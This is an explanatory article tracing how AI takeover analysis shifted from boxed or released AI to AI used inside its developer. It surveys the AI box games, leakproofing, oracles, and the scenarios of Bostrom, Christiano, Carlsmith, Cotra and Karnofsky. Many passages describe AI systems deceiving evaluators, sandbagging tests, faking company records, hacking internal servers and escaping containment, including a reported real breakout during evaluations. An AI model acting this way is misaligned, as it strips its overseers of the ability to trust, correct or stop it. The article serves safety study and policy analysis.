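# How internal deployment became a focus of AI takeover analysis

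## What is internal deployment?

Internal deployment is a company's use of its own AI system before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Engineers might have a new model write code, run experiments or prepare training data for months while nobody outside the company can use it. Between about 2022 and 2025, researchers who study how AI systems could take control from people came to see internal deployment as a likely starting point for a takeover. Much of the earlier writing had placed the start at an escape from a sealed computer or at a product's public release.

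### Takeover and misalignment

AI takeover means that AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. Loss of control is a broader term for people becoming unable to direct or stop an AI system, temporarily or permanently. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, focuses on severe cases, where regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this concern before there was an AI industry. Some experts now find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them first. Based on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the AI systems of that time could not cause a severe loss of control.

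On one account, a loss of control has three components: abilities that could undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a setting that gives an AI system the access and opportunity to do so.

A misaligned AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fitted its training but was not the one the researchers intended. Scheming is a more worrying form of misalignment. Unlike the coin agent, which hid nothing, a scheming system pursues misaligned goals covertly and strategically while appearing to cooperate.

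Two more terms recur in this debate. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that set the strength of the connections in its neural network and so shape its output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

Internal deployment changes the setting an AI works in. Bengio and colleagues break this setting down into how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. A customer-service chatbot scores low on all three, but an agent that works on a frontier developer's own servers may score higher.

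### The definition

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses almost the same words and adds that the system is already doing tasks and producing value, but not for anyone outside the organisation. In external deployment, the developer makes the system available to customers or the public.

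Apollo's wording drew on the first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by 96 experts. The report divides deployment into internal, for use by the system's developer, and external, for use by the public or private customers. It adds only one sentence about the internal kind, "Very little is publicly known about internal deployments," before describing how companies sell access.

The 2026 edition omits that sentence, but the judgement behind it has hardly changed. Bengio and colleagues list as an evidence gap that the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how most advanced models are developed, safeguarded, evaluated and deployed. This is particularly true, they write, of systems that companies use internally.

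### From training to release

The safety reports divide a model's lifecycle into six technical steps, from collecting data to monitoring after deployment, but four stages are enough to examine where danger begins.

In training, the developer sets the weights. The longest part occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and further rounds then shape the model's skills and behaviour. In testing, staff and sometimes outsiders run the model to find out what it can do, including whether it has dangerous abilities. In internal use, the company puts the model to work on its own tasks. Release, another name for external deployment, hands it to customers or the public. (The 2025 experts kept "model release" for passing on the trained model itself, for instance as weights that anyone can download. Ordinary usage calls both of these release, and both put the model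 in outsiders' hands.)

Suppose a company finishes training a model called Larch in March, and a test team examines it in April. In May the company connects Larch to its code repository, and Larch is soon drafting many of the changes to the software that will train its successor. Larch goes on sale in November, reaching the last of the four stages after six months of internal use.

Now suppose that in October the managers decide that rivals would learn too much from Larch's outputs and that their own engineers need the chips more than customers do, so they cancel the launch. Larch goes on writing code until its successor replaces it. Customers may get a smaller model that the company has trained to imitate Larch's outputs, a technique called distillation, but they never get Larch. Larch does the same work between May and October whether or not it launches, but a rule that requires safeguards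 "before release" takes effect only if there is a launch, and not until November.

Stix and colleagues estimated from OpenAI's public statements that GPT-4 was available inside the company for six months before its release. They also found that Meta deployed TestGen-LLM, a tool that writes software tests, only in-house, for Instagram and Facebook. These are scattered examples, and Stix and colleagues acknowledged that they had little public evidence.

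The stages can also overlap. Anthropic has said that its Mythos model was widely used inside the company during the later part of its development, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). Testing can also continue long after launch.

### Three hard cases

Suppose that in April the test team sets Larch a hacking exercise on a machine with a live internet connection. Bengio and colleagues define deployment as putting a system into operational use, which excludes this exercise because the company is measuring Larch, not using it for work. Apollo's phrase "access and/or usage" could stretch to cover it, since the testers have access and nobody outside does, but the narrower reading seems better. A model can still do harm during a test, depending on what it can reach, so danger before release includes more than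 danger from internal deployment. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of containment during internal evaluations and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the AI policy newsletter Transformer reported in *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*.

A model shared with a few outside partners is harder to classify. If ten chosen firms start using Larch in June, the 2025 experts' wording makes that external deployment, because private customers count. In everyday speech, though, such a model is still unreleased. Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), called Anthropic's Mythos "unreleased" and contrasted it with GPT-5.5, a version of which OpenAI was offering to the general public. It makes sense to call the ten firms' access a limited release, and to treat access for an outside institute that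 only examines the model as part of testing. But under a literal reading of Apollo's definition, Larch's internal deployment ends the day the ten firms log in, because the model is no longer available "exclusively" to its developer. That result is odd, since the developer's own engineers keep using Larch exactly as before.

The same word makes the definition harder to apply to a company tool built on a model already on sale. Customers can buy Larch, but not the agent that the engineers build on top of it, which can edit training code and start jobs on the company's chips. Apollo's definition concerns AI systems, and Stix and colleagues count the prompts and databases around a model as part of the system. The definition therefore still covers the agent, as a separate system that only the developer can use. It fits less well if the engineers use the same product that customers buy to work on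 the company's own code.

Charnock and colleagues drop "exclusively" for this reason. They define internally deployed models by the work they do, which they call privileged tasks: those that materially shape the developer's research, development or operational infrastructure. Generating training data is on their list, as are running evaluations, doing safety research and maintaining core infrastructure. For most concerns, they argue, it makes no difference whether customers can use the model too; people outside need to know how much autonomy it has inside and what controls apply. They reserve "unreleased models" for a related problem, that outsiders can hardly assess the abilities of a model they have never used, or the damage that a thief could do with it. (They attribute the exclusive wording to the *International AI Safety Report* as well. The 2025 edition has only "for use by the system's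 developer", which leaves room for a model that customers also use.)

Releasing a system doesn't remove the risk from its internal use. An agent with permission to rewrite training code is no safer because the developer also sells a version with fewer permissions. Still, the exclusive definition is useful because it marks the period when no outsider can try the system. The simplest approach is to reserve "internal deployment" for systems that only the developer can use, while recognizing that internal use continues after release.

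### Why the starting point matters

If danger begins at release, the developer has until then to prepare, and the safeguards are designed to prevent misuse by customers. The model must refuse harmful requests, filters must catch what it fails to refuse, and both must withstand "jailbreaks", which are prompts that users design to get around them.

If danger begins with internal use, safeguards must be in place by the day the first engineer or automated process gets the model. The company needs limits on what the model may touch, monitoring of what it does, and human review of the changes it makes to training software. Customer filters do little about a model that holds valid credentials for the company's servers, and they may be absent, since Kwon and Casper note that frontier companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. One safeguard already follows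 this earlier deadline, though it is brief. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview before wide internal use. If danger can begin in testing, even a check before internal use comes too late, and the test environment must be able to contain the model before anyone knows what it can do.

The starting point also determines who outside the company could notice a failure. Once a model is on sale, customers, academics, journalists and rivals can probe it, though their view is far from complete. Hashim wrote in Transformer that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert effort, but then could not properly verify the final configuration.

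Only employees and people the company invites can observe a purely internal system. Kwon and Casper describe a US federal scheme under which regulators could request code, data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to investigate, and a system used only inside a company gives them no indication. Whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment is an open question, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Some companies have given outsiders access. Anthropic let David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spend three weeks attacking part of its monitoring and security for internal agents, and he found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk report. Charnock and colleagues, who describe both cases, concede that without such access an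 outsider can hardly check what a company reports about its internal models.

### Three pictures of the AI

People who disagree about where danger begins often picture the AI differently. Some picture a powerful AI confined to an isolated computer, able to affect the world only through a narrow, guarded channel. Researchers call this boxing, and the worry is that the AI will break out or persuade someone to release it. Others picture a released product with many users, and focus on what the developer checked before launch. In a third picture, which became more common between 2022 and 2025, the AI works inside the company that developed it. It could be dangerous without escaping or being released to customers, because the company has already given it accounts, computing power and a role in building the next model.

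These pictures overlap in time. In a single week, a test team can run a model in a sandbox while customers pay to use the same model and a copy with staff permissions edits the code that will train its successor.

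## Where did earlier threat models say danger begins?

In the earliest threat models, danger begins when an AI escapes from a sealed computer. Later writers, including Paul Christiano and Joe Carlsmith, worried more about AI systems already deployed across the economy. Neither approach centres on an AI working on its developer's own servers, but both come closer to that case than one might expect.

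### The AI box

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superhuman AI, set out to test the claim that boxing could hold such an AI until its programmers were convinced it was safe. He expected an AI that thought faster and better than people to talk its way out through a text terminal. Anyone who disagreed could join him in a private chat, where he played the AI and they played a gatekeeper who could let it out. Yudkowsky would pay a small sum if the gatekeeper held firm for at least two hours.

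He played Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and both men announced afterwards that they had let him out. Those games had almost no agreed rules beyond secrecy and the two-hour minimum, but he later wrote a fuller set. The AI player may lie, and may dictate the result of any test that the gatekeeper claims to run on the AI, but may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but may resist by any means, including simply refusing to be convinced. The gatekeeper loses only by voluntarily deciding to free the AI, so accepting a blueprint for a machine that a real AI could use to escape doesn't count as a loss. Neither player may ever reveal anything except the outcome unless both consent.

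Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and that seems right. Because of the secrecy, nobody else can examine the arguments that worked, or rule out that a gatekeeper gave in for some reason that wouldn't apply to a real AI. In 2008 he reported three more games, against people who had offered stakes in the thousands of dollars. He won one and lost two. Tuxedage later reported one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, and wrote a new version of the rules after finding the original lacking. Another player reported a loss in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. These games support the modest conclusion that someone who feels certain beforehand that no argument could move them may be wrong. They don't show how often people would free a real AI or how persuasive a machine could be.

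The game also simplifies the gatekeeper's position by giving one person both the ability and the right to free the AI. Yudkowsky noted that under lax security a real AI might escape by persuading a night janitor who had a cellphone, but he set that case aside, and he left games with a committee of gatekeepers for others to try. The game doesn't represent how access is granted at a company, where many people have some authority over what a model can reach and grant access piece by piece for ordinary business reasons. For example, an engineer might give an AI an account because it needs one for its work.

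### Simulated worlds and oracles

In a 2009 talk, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed creating AI inside simulated worlds from which nothing could leak. According to *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of the talk, he thought simulated evolution was the most plausible route to intelligence far beyond the human level, and a virtual world was the safest place for it.

Chalmers's 2010 paper was more guarded. He reasoned that an AI with no effect on people would be useless to them, so they must at least be able to observe it, and observation already lets information out. The people in charge will also have some way to give the AI more access to the real world, so an AI that knows about them could try to persuade them to use it. It could describe the diseases it would cure if they connected it, and how many people will die while they hesitate. A leakproof world must therefore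 also keep information from getting in. Its designers shouldn't talk to the AI or let it read human texts, and they should leave as few signs as possible that anyone designed its world. Even then, Chalmers thought a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) would almost certainly escape if it wanted to.

He still recommended the method for early and weaker systems. Researchers could study them for a while, slow the simulation down if they disliked what they saw, and keep the bad ones isolated. He added that switching the simulation off might be unacceptable, since it would amount to genocide if the AIs were conscious. If systems seemed helpful, people could lower the barriers in stages, first allowing limited communication and later giving the AIs physical devices in the real world and access to their own code.

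Chalmers conceded that many of the benefits of advanced AI may come from access to the real world. This is a strong objection to leakproofing as a plan for industry, because a company that builds an AI to do useful work will want to give it that access. Today's language models also fail his conditions, because their training begins with an enormous collection of human writing.

*Thinking inside the box*, published in 2012 by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, relaxes the ban on communication by examining an "oracle", an AI that can only answer questions. If doctors ask an oracle how to treat a disease, it can't make the drug, so someone must read the answer, judge it and carry it out. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous, because its answers can influence the people who read them.

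*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion paper, lists traps and social engineering among the dangers, along with the possibility that people become dependent on the oracle. Unlike escape, dependence can happen while the oracle stays confined, if people forget how to manage without its answers.

*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) later proposed a "counterfactual" oracle, designed to have no incentive to manipulate. In some randomly chosen rounds, a device erases the answer before anyone can read it. The oracle earns a reward only in those rounds, based on how well its unread answer matches what then happens. A manipulative answer can't increase the reward, because nobody reads the rewarded answers. The paper's other design limits how much information an answer can carry, for example by making the oracle choose from a short list. Both designs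 suit forecasts and multiple-choice questions, but they would be hard to apply to an AI that has to make hundreds of edits to a company's software, each with consequences that depend on someone using it.

In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) treated Chalmers's proposal as a computer security problem. Since the 1970s, security researchers had studied how to stop a program from leaking data, including through covert channels such as the timing of its operations. For AI, the problem is how to keep an intelligent program from exchanging unauthorised information with the outside. Yampolskiy reviewed existing solutions and their shortcomings, then proposed a protocol for safer confinement. He claimed only that it might delay the harm while people benefited from the superintelligence.

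### Bostrom's four phases

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) included the box in a complete story of AI takeover. Bostrom assumed for the sake of the story that the AI wants power and has no equals. He warned readers not to focus on the details, since a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any human could. The AI's physical position changes over the story's four phases.

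In the pre-criticality phase, researchers build a "seed AI", a system that can improve its own intelligence. At first it depends on human programmers for most of the work, but it does more itself as it improves. During this phase, the AI is on the computers of the project that built it.

The AI is still inside the lab during the recursive self-improvement phase. It has become better at designing AI than the programmers are, and each improvement makes it better at finding the next. Bostrom called the resulting surge an intelligence explosion. The AI can use its skill at improving itself to develop whatever other skills it needs, including strategy, persuasion and hacking. By the end of the phase it far surpasses everyone on the project, and it may still be inside the lab.

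The AI escapes in the third phase, covert preparation. It makes a long-term plan and hides its abilities and aims, perhaps by acting cooperative and docile. If the project has confined it to an isolated computer, it persuades the gatekeepers to give it an internet connection, or hacks its way out. It then spreads over the internet to gain hardware and knowledge, earns or steals money, and recruits people to act for it. In one illustration that Bostrom borrowed, the AI starts with internet access, so it doesn't have to escape. It works out how to design proteins, emails orders to laboratories that synthesise DNA, and finds somebody it can pay, blackmail or fool into mixing the vials that arrive by post. The mixture forms a primitive molecular-scale machine, which the AI uses to build better ones.

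Overt implementation comes last, once the AI is strong enough that it no longer needs secrecy. By then it can act almost anywhere, and it may attack humanity with a weapon it has prepared or build over the planet for its own purposes.

In Bostrom's scenario, the AI escapes in the third phase, but the danger seems to begin earlier. The AI can escape only because it improved itself in the second phase, while still on the developer's premises. If the staff fail to notice or stop that self-improvement, the later steps mostly require planning.

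Bostrom also had a reason to focus on one AI in one project. He defined a crossover point, after which the AI's own efforts drive most of its improvement. Suppose a project takes nine months to get from roughly human ability to the crossover point and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and the leading project starts six months before the runner-up. The leader finishes in month 12, but the runner-up reaches the crossover point only in month 15. In those three months, the leader could disable its rivals and make its control permanent. Bostrom called a lead of that kind a decisive strategic advantage.

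In Bostrom's scenario, the winning AI may run on many machines, but its parts are perfectly loyal, so none would become an informant as a disgruntled employee might. Holden Karnofsky later contrasted this lone superintelligence with a large population of AIs about as capable as people.

### The treacherous turn

Boxing is supposed to give people time to watch the AI and decide whether to trust it. Bostrom argued that they may learn very little by watching, because an AI with bad aims will behave as well in the box as one with good aims if it is clever enough to see that good behaviour will get it out. He called the moment when such an AI, having cooperated while it was weak, becomes strong enough to strike without warning the "treacherous turn".

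Suppose the researchers think their AI is equally likely to be friendly or unfriendly, and that either kind would pass their tests 99% of the time. If the AI passes, the chance that it is friendly is still 50%. If an unfriendly AI would instead pass only 10% of the time, a pass raises that chance to about 91%. Bostrom argues that an unfriendly AI becomes less likely to fail as it becomes more capable, which makes a pass weaker evidence that the AI is friendly.

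Bostrom applied the same reasoning to tests of an AI's abilities. An AI might fail the harder tests on purpose, or report less progress than it had made, to avoid alarming people too soon. Programmers could secretly inspect its code and internal workings, but it might guess that they were doing so. He also imagined an AI that accepts its own shutdown if it expects the programmers to build a successor with similar goals. It could malfunction in a reassuring way, so that they draw a false lesson and trust the next system more.

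One of his examples involves no early deception. Someone gives an AI the goal of making its sponsor happy, and for years it does this by working well and being pleasant company. Then it becomes able to put electrodes in the sponsor's brain, which serves the stated goal better. The AI's goal is the same throughout, but no earlier test would have included this option.

Bostrom set the argument in a story about overconfidence. In it, cars, robots and military drones become safer over decades as they become smarter, and the people who predicted disaster look foolish. A research group then tests its seed AI in a sandbox, gets excellent results, and goes ahead. The AI systems long used across society do no great harm themselves, but their record misleads people about the safety of the new system in the laboratory.

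The treacherous turn is an argument that good test results can mislead, but it doesn't include an estimate of how often they will. It assumes an AI that understands its situation, cares about the distant future, and hides its aims well from the first time that hiding matters. A less capable schemer might act too early and give itself away, which would warn its developers. How reassuring this is depends heavily on how fast the AI improves, and in Bostrom's main scenario it improves very fast.

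### Failure across society

Paul Christiano, then an AI safety researcher at OpenAI, doubted the scenario in which a powerful, malicious AI surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he described a world that already runs largely on machine learning and gradually goes wrong.

In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a whimper," people lose control partly because it is easier to train AI systems on what people can measure than on what they actually want. A city can train a system to reduce reported crime, which may at first also reduce crime. As the system improves, it may also lower the figure by discouraging people from reporting crimes. Similarly, companies run by AI may pursue profit in ways that end up deceiving customers and capturing regulators. People notice and correct some of these failures, but the corrections rely on measurements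 too. Human reasoning gradually has less effect until people can no longer control what happens, even if nobody takes over on any particular day.

He also described a faster ending, which he called "going out with a bang." Training selects for good performance, and a system that seeks influence for its own sake may perform well for a long time because that gains it more influence. Tests that catch the obvious cases may miss subtler ones. Eventually, many such systems could be operating across many institutions, behaving properly as long as doing so serves that goal. A war, natural disaster or large cyberattack could then lead a few of them to misbehave. Their failures would put other systems in conditions they never met in training, causing those to fail too. Afterwards, people may be unable to regain control of the systems they had come to depend on.

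This resembles a treacherous turn without a central plotter. Everyone has some form of access to the AI, an enormous number of copies run, and it may affect whatever firms and governments have delegated to it. The whimper seems better supported than the bang, since people and institutions already chase bad measures without help from AI. The bang depends on systems from different makers failing together. If they fail at different times or catch each other's errors, a shock would do limited damage.

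### Carlsmith's deployment step

Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, turned the worry about power-seeking AI into a chain of six claims. His report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) concerns systems that outperform people at important tasks such as science or hacking, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how power works. He gave each claim a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

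- By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
- There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
- It will be much harder to build versions that don't seek power in unintended ways than versions that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
- Some deployed systems will then seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
- This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
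- The result will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplied together, the six probabilities come to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The product is only as reliable as the six guesses, and moderate changes to a few of them change it a lot. If the third and fifth were both 80%, the total would be about 21%.

In the deployment step of his argument, Carlsmith has to explain why anyone would use a dangerous system. He argues that the people deciding may not know it is dangerous, because it behaves well during testing, or may know and take the chance. Whoever deploys it gets the profit or the lead over a rival, while the whole world bears the risk. When many developers face this choice, a dangerous system gets deployed if even one of them chooses badly. His argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion or a single dominant AI.

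In his six claims, Carlsmith writes that systems are "deployed" without saying to whom. The danger depends on whether a system, once in use, meets situations in which it seeks power, and that could happen on a company's own servers as well as on a customer's. On the natural reading, the imaginary model Larch is deployed from May, when it starts work inside its company. Carlsmith's argument therefore covers internal deployment, although he doesn't distinguish it from release in them. Larch's hacking test in April is a less clear case, since nobody has yet decided to put the model to use. But Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking include breaking out of a contained environment and making backup copies, so he plainly had such behaviour in mind.

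The entries on the number of copies are partly inference, as writers on confinement seldom discussed it.

| Model | Who has access | What the AI may touch | Copies | What starts the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI box | One gatekeeper | A text channel | One | The gatekeeper agrees to free it |
| Chalmers's leakproof world | Observers who avoid contact with it | Its own simulated world | Possibly many AIs, in separate worlds | Information leaks in or out |
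| Oracle AI | People who ask it questions | Nothing, except through its answers | One | A reader acts on a manipulative answer, or people become dependent |
| Bostrom's phases | The project's staff | Its own design, then the internet | One agent, later on many machines | Self-improvement outruns the staff, and escape follows |
| Christiano | Firms, governments and the public | Whatever they delegate | Very many, from different makers | No single event; people lose the ability to correct failures |
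| Carlsmith | Whoever deploys it | Whatever its deployment allows, and what it then gains | One or many | A deployed system seeks power |

### Did these authors overlook the lab?

It would be easy to conclude that earlier writers watched the exits and forgot the building. Their texts don't bear that out.

Bostrom's takeover scenario begins inside a developer, which he thought might be hard to find. He wrote that a secret project could use ordinary software work as a front, and that only careful analysis of its code would show what it was really doing. He also suggested that an AI good at strategy might gain from its position without escaping, by arranging to become the system that the programmers choose to improve.

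*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) goes further and argues that danger can begin during the laboratory's own tests, before an AI is used, let alone released. Careful researchers will test a human-level AI before using it, but an AI with certain goals would have reason to tamper with the test environment, persuade its operators to do something dangerous, or put copies of itself on the internet. Developers later began to test models for that last ability, under the name self-exfiltration.

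Christiano's essay was about society, but in one remark he acknowledged that his picture assumes fairly broad deployment, which becomes less likely the faster AI progresses. If progress were fast enough, he expected essentially the same problems to appear within an AI lab instead of across the world.

These models mostly lack a developer that deliberately gives its AI broad access because the AI is useful. Bostrom came closest to describing one. His seed AI does a growing share of the research, which amounts to automating AI research. But its job is to improve itself, and he wrote little about what else it would be allowed to access or who would review its changes. After that stage, the AI is either confined or secretly plotting. He did not describe large numbers of AIs working as staff, with accounts and deadlines, some of them writing code that their human colleagues barely read.

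The difference affects what a safeguard has to do. A gatekeeper watches one channel and loses little by refusing every request, but a manager who refuses access to an AI engineer loses the work it would have done, and a rival may accept the risk. To get anything done, the manager has to grant access that would count as a failure of the box. Monitoring changes too, because the reviewer must pick out a harmful edit among thousands of useful ones.

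Speed probably explains much of the gap. In Bostrom's faster scenarios, an AI soon goes from needing its programmers' help to surpassing them all, so there is little time to employ it as staff. If that transition takes years, companies have to decide every week what their AIs may do. By the summer, Larch's engineers would have given their AI a network connection, a large supply of computing power and colleagues who often act on its suggestions, all of which Bostrom's AI had to spend the third phase getting by stealth.

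## How did takeover scenarios move inside the developer?

Starting in 2022, people wrote scenarios about an AI that its developer has put to work. That year, Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky each described a company running a huge number of copies of its own model. Leopold Aschenbrenner described such copies doing AI research in 2024, and a group of forecasters wrote a similar month-by-month story in 2025. The scenarios differ in where the copies run, what work they do, who checks on them, and whether the AI needs a public release to take over.

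### Alex goes to work

Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, published her story in July 2022. In it, an imaginary company called Magma trains a single model, Alex, to do research and development the way a remote worker would, by looking at a screen and pressing keys. Magma first trains Alex to predict text and video, then to imitate people at computers, and then rewards it on a wide range of tasks, mostly according to how human evaluators judge the results.

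Cotra assumed that Magma would race to build the most powerful model it could, that this way of training would be enough to produce an AI that can advance science by itself, and that Magma would take only basic precautions against a takeover. She thought a takeover was more likely than not if all three assumptions held. She wanted to know what would happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent one, and wasn't predicting that the assumptions would hold.

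During training, Alex stays in what Cotra called a lab setting. It has no direct connection to the internet and works with downloaded copies of the parts it needs. Engineers can easily shut it down or go back to an older version. But its evaluators make mistakes. If an evaluator believes something false, for example, Alex may score higher by agreeing than by giving the right answer. Alex understands how its training works, including the psychology of the people who score it, so it learns to do whatever scores well while appearing honest. Cotra called this "playing the training game". Alex passes every safety test that Magma could devise before it leaves the lab.

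Magma then deploys hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex. Cotra uses "deploy" in an unusual way, to mean that Alex begins to act directly on the outside world, through the internet and whatever other access its tasks require, regardless of who is allowed to use it. The copies do research that matters to Magma's profits, such as developing better chips, robots and software for training AI. They run in Magma's data centre, and Magma's researchers keep training them based on how well that work turns out.

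Most of this is internal deployment as Apollo later defined it, since Cotra never describes a customer using Alex directly. But Alex's work has effects outside Magma. The copies design software and computer chips, order synthetic DNA, move money and write emails, and Magma may have them improve its products for customers or trade on financial markets. Cotra evidently pictured Alex managing work far removed from AI research as well, because one of her examples of a decision too detailed for people to judge is how many widgets a factory in Tulsa should make, though she doesn't say who owns the factory.

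The research also strengthens Alex. Better chips let Magma run more copies, profits buy more chips, and improvements in AI software make each copy more capable. Before long, Magma's staff understand events about as well as someone from 1700 would understand a sped-up film of the next three centuries. They still give rewards, but have to base them on crude signs such as whether profits are rising.

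At that point, Cotra argues, obedience stops being Alex's best strategy. If Alex cares about the reward that Magma records on its computers, it can seize those computers, enter the highest possible number and stop anyone from changing it back. If Alex has picked up other goals, it can still pursue them better without people retraining it. If one copy tries to take over too early and Magma catches it, punishing the attempt in training may only teach Alex to wait until it can't fail.

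The weak point in Cotra's argument is the step from deception sometimes earning more reward to Alex becoming deceptive. Some people had suggested to her that honesty or obedience might be simpler for a model to learn, so that training would settle on it even if it earned somewhat less reward. She found their arguments unconvincing and thought it dangerous to rely on them. Her story can't settle the question, because it is based on reasoning about incentives rather than on an experiment.

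Alex needs access to the real world to take over, but it doesn't need a public release. Cotra called the sharp line between lab and deployment a simplification. She expected companies to train and improve models over many years of use, with no clear boundary between using one model and training the next. In that case, Alex's predecessors would already have been in use for years, and a takeover would have no obvious start.

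### Karnofsky's 300 million workers

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) is about whether AI systems could win a conflict with humanity. He set aside why they might start one and asked readers to suppose that AIs with roughly human abilities coordinated against people. He thought they might win by numbers alone, whereas Bostrom's AI wins because it is far cleverer than anyone else.

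His calculation starts with two estimates, based on an earlier report by Cotra, that assume human-level AI arrives around 2036. Training the first such system takes about 10^30 operations (single steps of arithmetic), and running one copy takes about 10^14 operations per second.

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computing power used to train the AI could instead run about 300 million copies of it for a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, and around 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and find ways to run more copies on each.

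The result is a ratio of two guesses, so an error in either changes it directly. If a copy needs ten times as much computing to run as assumed, the company gets 30 million workers, which is still an enormous workforce. The calculation also uses the number of operations rather than the number of chips, so the number of copies that could run at once depends on how long training took. The same chips could run about 300 million copies at once if training took a year, or more than a billion if it took three months.

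In Karnofsky's appendix, all of the copies start out at the company that first builds the system, which quickly puts hundreds of millions of them to work. Some look for ways to run AI more cheaply, while others develop inventions and trading strategies for the company to profit from. Karnofsky expected other businesses, and perhaps armies, to adopt the AIs over time, but noted that the situation could be dangerous even if they didn't.

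The AIs' main problem is that people could switch off the buildings they run in, so they need what Karnofsky called an "AI headquarters", a place where they can work safe from shutdown. They might get one by persuading or threatening people into renting servers for them. They might also stay where they are and use the developer's data centre as their headquarters. Karnofsky suggested that the AIs might find security holes in the company's own servers and use them to fake their records. Managers would see hundreds of millions of AI workers making money, while the AIs were really using the servers to make plans, send money to outside accounts or recruit allies.

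This is an early description of what researchers later called a rogue deployment inside the company. Karnofsky offered it as one possibility among several and didn't estimate how long AIs could keep up the deception. The AIs would have to deceive the company's accountants as well as its engineers, since work that earns nothing eventually shows up as missing revenue.

He also considered a more cautious world, in which people run only a few human-level AIs. That might be no safer, because there would be plenty of spare computing power and few other AIs competing for it. Escape matters again in this scenario, because a single AI could hack into enough servers to make some copies of itself, recruit a few people and grow from there.

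### Could anyone employ them?

One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that hundreds of millions of new workers could be useful within a year. A manager at a commodity trading firm who suddenly got a million new staff would have to write job descriptions and create a hierarchy before most of them could do anything. A thousand office workers are harder to direct than a thousand robots in a mine, because they have to do their tasks in the right order and avoid undoing each other's work. New products also need prototypes, trials, regulatory approval and salespeople, all of which take time however many researchers a company has.

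The reader also had doubts about the funding. At 2021 prices, 10^30 operations would have cost around $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's yearly economic output. Even if prices fell a long way by 2036, a government would probably help pay, and it might prioritize weapons and surveillance over scientific research.

These are good reasons to doubt that the copies would make their owner rich in a year. They weaken the takeover argument less, as the reader acknowledged. Karnofsky's AIs have to plan together and avoid shutdown, and they could do both even if nobody had found them profitable work. The reply also mentions ways around the management problem: research may split easily into separate pieces, and more capable AIs could supervise the rest. But if AIs supervise AIs, people have fewer chances to notice something wrong. The reply also suggests where the AI headquarters might be. If rival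 countries built fortified research sites with their own power supplies, the AIs would already be somewhere hard to attack.

Karnofsky returned to Magma later in 2022, in a series of posts he called "nearcasting". In them, he asked how people should handle transformative AI if it arrived soon, in a world much like the present one. Magma thinks it is between six months and two years ahead of its competitors. If it uses Alex too early, it may cause the disaster itself, and if it waits, a less careful developer may catch up. Karnofsky hoped that Magma could use its AIs during that time for safety research, among other things. Magma would then be relying on those AIs before anyone had established that they were safe.

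### Only the research has to be automated

*Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, focuses on automating a narrower kind of work, AI research. Aschenbrenner had worked on AI alignment at OpenAI. He thought it plausible that models would be able to do the job of an AI researcher by 2027, and he pointed out that a company could then automate its own research, which would lead to better AI, without having to automate the rest of the economy.

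He imagined the equivalent of about 100 million researchers running on the developer's chips and making ten years of algorithmic progress in a year or less. The objection about absorbing new workers largely doesn't apply here, because AI research consists mostly of writing code and running experiments on computers, and a company that does it already has the code, the computers and the managers. But experiments also need chips, so the developer's supply would limit how many the researchers could run.

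Much of Aschenbrenner's alarm about conditions inside the companies was about spies, since he thought China could easily steal the most important secrets. He also worried about control, though he didn't write a detailed takeover story. He thought a company might go from roughly human-level systems to vastly superhuman ones within months. Methods that depend on people understanding an AI's work would fail partway through, while the company was relying on AIs to do most of its research. This process depends very little on customers, except perhaps for money to buy chips.

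### Agent-1 to Agent-5

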